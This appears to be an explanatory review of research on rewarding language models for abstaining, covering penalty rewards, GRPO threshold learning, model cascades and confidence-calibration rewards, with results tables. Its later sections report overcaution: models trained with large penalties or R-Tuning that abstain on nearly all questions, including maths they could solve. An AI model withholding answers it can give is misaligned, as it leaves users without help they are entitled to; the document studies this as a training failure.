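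The newest model in these studies appears to be Claude Sonnet 5. Kim and Jung tested it with only one penalty, on questions where abstaining was always best, so their results don't show whether it would respond to a different penalty. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard includes newer models, but it also applies only one penalty, so it doesn't show this either.

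## Training language models with penalties for wrong answers

Developers usually teach models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns no more than an error. This training gives models no reason to abstain, which may be why so few models respond to a penalty in the prompt. Several research groups have therefore put the penalty into the reward, which becomes 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer.

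If a model gets a certain kind of question right 30% of the time, then under the standard reward, answering earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0. With a penalty of 1/4, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7/4 = 0.125, which is still better than abstaining. With a penalty of 1, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining is better.

Penalising errors does not encourage abstention if abstaining is penalised just as much. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the three-valued reward with one that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. Under the second reward, the same model would average −0.4 by answering and −1 by abstaining, so it should always guess.

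### How training finds the threshold

The model doesn't have to calculate its confidence for this to work. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model produces a group of responses to the same question. Training then makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

Suppose a model gives ten responses to one question, of which three are right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the average reward is (3 − 5)/10 = −0.2. The two abstentions earn 0, which is above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. With a penalty of 1/4, the average is (3 − 1.25)/10 = 0.175, so the model becomes less likely to abstain. With a penalty of L, abstaining becomes more likely when there are fewer than L times as many right answers as wrong ones, which means the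 share of answers that are right is below the usual threshold of L/(1 + L).

The model learns when to abstain only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. If all ten responses are answers, there is no abstention to encourage, and if all ten are abstentions, they all earn 0, so the scores give no basis for favouring one over another.

### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call training with this reward Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested whether stating the penalty in a prompt would be enough to make models abstain. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On 1,273 medical questions from MedQA, no model chose "I don't know", although the models got between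 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 25, even a model that got 6% wrong would average at most 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 points per question.

Some of the same models did abstain on GPQA's harder science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. But a model can also generate reasons to abstain and still answer. In one GSM8K transcript with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3's output described a question about salaries as ambiguous and "I don't know" as the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

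For the training experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 80,000 logic puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model had to identify the knights and knaves from what the islanders said about one another. The researchers trained separate versions with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They prompted every version to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident but never mentioned the penalty, so each version could learn its confidence threshold only from the rewards.

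The table shows approximate results on new puzzles, partly calculated from the scores that the researchers report at different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 77.5% | 3% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 66% | 0.6% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 91% | 60% | under 1% | 40% |

A penalty of 1 removed 13 wrong answers per hundred puzzles and lost about 6 right ones. Raising it from 1 to 5 removed only another 2.4 wrong answers and lost nearly 12 more right ones. Chow saw the same pattern in machines that read printed text.

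The versions with moderate penalties abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so they were choosing sensibly when to abstain. But this choice is easier with these puzzles than with most questions. The hard puzzles contain nested "if and only if" statements, which a model can spot before it starts. They also often took more than the 4,096 tokens (word fragments) the model was allowed, and the penalty for exceeding that limit was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer. In contrast, a trivia question about an obscure person may look just as easy as one about a famous person.

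### Passing a question to a less cautious model

Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the versions in a cascade. Each puzzle goes first to the version trained with a penalty of 10. If that version abstains, the puzzle goes to the version trained with a penalty of 5, and so on through 2, 1 and 0. The cascade got 88.1% of the puzzles right and 11.5% wrong, using an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle. The version trained without a penalty also got about 88% right by majority vote, but that took 64 attempts per puzzle.

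The last model in the cascade almost never abstains, so the cascade answers nearly every puzzle. With a penalty of 5, it would score 88.1 − 57.5 = 30.6 points per hundred puzzles, while the model trained with that penalty scores about 63 on its own. Someone who loses a lot from errors would do better to stop the cascade before the models that abstain less often and leave some puzzles unanswered.

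A model can also retry questions on which it abstained. When the model trained with a penalty of 1 could attempt each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, the share it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and the share it got wrong rose from 3% to 7%. About four in five of the extra answers were right, well above the 50% threshold, so the model had been abstaining on many puzzles it could solve on another attempt.

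### How many right answers does caution lose?

Wei and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SimpleQA) tested a penalty of 1 for wrong answers to factual questions. They trained models on CRAG, a set of questions with web pages that may help answer them, and tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and access to retrieved documents.

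| Training reward (right / abstain / wrong) | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | −16.4 |
| 1 / −1 / −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 4.5 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 25.6 |

The three-valued reward produced 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the reward that treats abstentions as errors. It therefore gives a better model for anyone whose penalty for a wrong answer is above 7.8/28.9, or about 0.27, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 21%. If the two trained models had about the same knowledge, only about a fifth of the withheld answers would have been right, so withholding most of them was correct.

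The loss of correct answers can be larger when a model has to answer from memory. Without documents, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 22.7% of the questions right before training, 28.6% after training with the two-valued reward and 18.6% after training with the three-valued one. Training with the three-valued reward also reduced its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. A higher reward raises the threshold, as in the I-CALM prompts. These are Llama's results on CRAG:

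| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They concluded that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, because the model trained with it had the highest net score. But the net score sets a threshold of 50%, so it favours a model trained for that threshold. If the final marking also gives half a point for abstaining, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points per hundred questions to 49.2. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the threshold in the reward controls how cautious the model becomes than that one threshold is best for everyone.

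### When a model stops answering

In the puzzle experiment, the version trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything, so it averaged 0 points per puzzle. The version trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered, above the 95% accuracy required at a penalty of 20, and it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with that higher penalty. The collapse was therefore a failure of training, since the model was capable of a better policy.

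The likely cause is that a model learns to abstain before it learns to solve the puzzles reliably. Early in training, it often answers wrongly or runs out of space, so with a large penalty nearly every attempt scores below an abstention. Once it abstains on everything, every reward is 0 and it cannot discover that some answers would score higher. The version trained with a penalty of 10 was abstaining on 90% of puzzles about a quarter of the way through training, but it still answered some, and its abstention rate later fell to about 40%.

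An unreliable grader can cause a collapse even with a modest penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong, got almost none right and abstained on the rest. A program that only matches text will reject many right answers because of their wording. If it accepts a share g of the right answers, an answer earns the reward with probability gp instead of p, and is worth giving only when

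p > t/g.

If the threshold is 50% and the grader accepts 70% of right answers, the model should abstain unless its confidence is above 71%. If the grader accepts only half of right answers, even an answer that is certain to be right scores no better on average than abstaining.

Training a model on examples of abstention has led to a similar result. In R-Tuning, which Wei and colleagues used for comparison, the developer finds questions that a model keeps getting wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. Before this training on CRAG, Llama got 83% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right. Afterwards, it got 2.4% right and abstained on 91%. When trained with the three-valued reward instead, it got 84.6% right and abstained on only 2.7%, although it had learned to abstain on difficult factual questions.

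### Training on thresholds in the prompt

Each of these models has a single level of caution built in. A developer who wants one model for many users could instead state a different threshold in each training question and set the penalty to match. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at ByteDance by training Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. They drew each threshold at random between 0 and 100% and used the wording from Kalai and colleagues' preprint. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold, even zero.

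Terven and colleagues ran a similar experiment on factual questions with Qwen3-14B. For a threshold t, their reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the penalty rule divided by 1 + L. They trained with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested at 65% and 85%. They compared the trained models with their two methods for deciding outside the model whether to show an answer. The first, here called the filter, is the corrected true-or-false judgement. The second, here called the selector, is the separately trained copy. The table shows results on TriviaQA, averaged over both test thresholds.

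| Method | Coverage | Share of answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Trained model, penalty matches the prompt | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Trained model, penalty always set for 75% | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious but hardly more responsive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the trained model's coverage by 2.0 percentage points when the penalty matched the prompt, and by 2.2 points when the penalty never changed. The same increase lowered the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%.

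The scores are less conclusive than they look in the table. The researchers trained each version three times, and matching the penalty to the prompt helped in two of the runs and hurt in the third. Each run also used only 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000. The study therefore doesn't show that a filter or selector beats reinforcement learning in general, but it does show that they take little compute. Three selectors took 1.9 hours to train, and twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7. In an earlier phase, training with penalties clearly helped the same model. It scored 0.17 points per question higher on TriviaQA than it did after training with a reward of 1 or 0.

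Terven and colleagues give one reason a model might not learn to use the stated threshold. Suppose it gives eight answers to a question, two right and six wrong. At a threshold of 65%, the rewards are 0.35 and −0.65, averaging −0.4. At 85%, they are 0.15 and −0.85, averaging −0.6. In both cases, the right answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so training changes the model in the same way. The threshold makes a difference only if at least one of the eight responses is an abstention.

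Very large penalties may have added to the difficulty at ByteDance, where a threshold of 99% meant losing 99 points for a wrong answer. But large penalties can't be the whole explanation, because Terven and colleagues' rewards always stayed between −1 and 1. The behaviour of Moon's fine-tuned OLMo 3, which learned from examples instead of rewards, also depended heavily on how the prompt expressed the rule.

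### Rewarding a stated confidence

After their failed attempt, Wu and colleagues stopped giving the model a threshold. Their model answers every question and states a confidence q, and a program withholds the answer if q is below the user's threshold. To get a reward for training, they averaged the penalty rule over all thresholds. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result is

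reward = y − (q − y)²,

or one point for being right, minus the Brier score. This is twice the average worked out earlier for a student facing every threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the same formula, which they reached by adding the Brier score to the standard reward. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

A model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.6q − q² on average when it reports confidence q. That is 0.09 if it reports 30%, −0.27 if it reports 90% and 0 if it reports 0%. Reporting the true probability earns the most because the Brier score is strictly proper. A model that does so averages p² when it is right with probability p, so it also earns more by giving answers that are more likely to be correct.

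The logarithmic score would not work in place of the Brier score. Suppose the reward is one point for a right answer minus the logarithmic loss. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence then averages 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score can avoid this problem if it is bounded, as the Brier score is, and the bonus for being right is large enough.

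Wu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, and theirs is safe. They averaged over thresholds, giving extra weight to those near 0 and 100% but leaving out the most extreme ones. This averaging produces a big enough bonus for right answers by itself.

### What the two confidence rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. On test questions with all the necessary text, it got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% after training with the standard reward. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37. When they trained on mathematics problems, accuracy was again almost the same (72.7% against 72.9%),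 and the gap shrank from 26 points to 10.

Most of the gain on HotpotQA was in calibration. The model's Brier score was 0.21, but stating 62% confidence for every answer would have given 0.24. In mathematics, a second model trained only to judge the answers was better than RLCR at telling right from wrong. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. However, running a second large model takes more compute.

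On six other sets of questions, the average gap was 21 points with RLCR, 46 with the standard reward and 40 before training. A 21-point gap is still large for anyone applying a 90% threshold. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

Wu and colleagues report that their small model, trained on mathematics, expressed uncertainty better than frontier models. Their main measure is how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model can abstain. This measure compares each model with itself, so a model that starts with many errors has more room to improve. Readers can also use their figures to calculate a net score for each model at a threshold of 50%. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The confidence training included no factual questions like those in SimpleQA.

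| Model | BeyondAIME: right if it answers everything | BeyondAIME: net score | SimpleQA: right if it answers everything | SimpleQA: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | −37 | 6.2% | −80 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence training | 39.5% | 18 | 5.8% | −40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 10 | 54.5% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 40 | 43.8% | 17 |

In mathematics, the small model scored a net 18 points per hundred problems after training with the confidence reward, compared with −25 after training with the standard reward. The model trained with the confidence reward also scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could solve many more of the problems but was badly overconfident.

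The SimpleQA result is much weaker. Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration there as comparable to some frontier models' and conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The net score improved by 40 points, so some of it did transfer. But the model could correctly answer roughly 6% of the questions and was still so overconfident that it would have scored far better by abstaining on everything.

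Some ordinary training methods already produce a usable confidence estimate. In proximal policy optimisation, a second network called the critic learns to predict the reward by minimising squared error. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction estimates the chance of being right. The critic's calibration error was 6 points on BeyondAIME, the lowest of any method, but 67 points on SimpleQA, so it generalised to new questions even less well than the stated confidence did.

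### Choosing between a trained threshold and a stated confidence

The choice between training with a fixed penalty and training a model to state its confidence depends mainly on whether the developer knows the penalty in advance. If a product always needs the same threshold, the model can learn it through training with a fixed penalty, and users see either an answer or "I don't know". If the penalty differs between users or questions, the developer would need a separate model for each penalty, as in the cascade. A single model that states its confidence can serve all users, because the developer can change the threshold without retraining it.

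A stated confidence is also easier to correct than a built-in threshold. If the model turns out to be overconfident on legal questions, a company can adjust the stated confidence without training the model again, as it would have to do with a built-in threshold.

Both methods can lose right answers, but at different times. A model trained with a fixed penalty withholds some of them during training, and then gets no training in answering the questions it declines. A model that states its confidence answers every question, so it continues to be trained on all of them and can't stop answering. But Damani and colleagues' figure of 62.1% counts all those answers, and a user who applies a confidence threshold will lose some of the right ones too.

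A stated confidence is useful only if somebody acts on it. Wei and colleagues object that a model that always answers will give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge, even if it is perfectly calibrated. This objection doesn't apply if a program withholds answers whose confidence falls below the threshold, but a chatbot that prints "20% confident" under a fluent false answer leaves the decision to the reader.

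In a long answer, confidence ratings can mark the doubtful parts. Wu and colleagues had their model rate its confidence in each step of a solution, although they could reward it only for the final answer. When they multiplied the ratings to get an overall confidence, ten steps at 80% each gave 11%, so the overall figure could be realistic even though the rating for each step was too high. Using the lowest rating as the overall confidence worked better, because the model then had to identify its weakest step.

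The evidence is clearest when the threshold has to vary. Researchers at ByteDance found that stating the threshold in the prompt failed, but training the same model to state its confidence succeeded on mathematics. It is still unclear which method is better for a single fixed threshold, because no one in these studies trained the same model both ways on the same questions.
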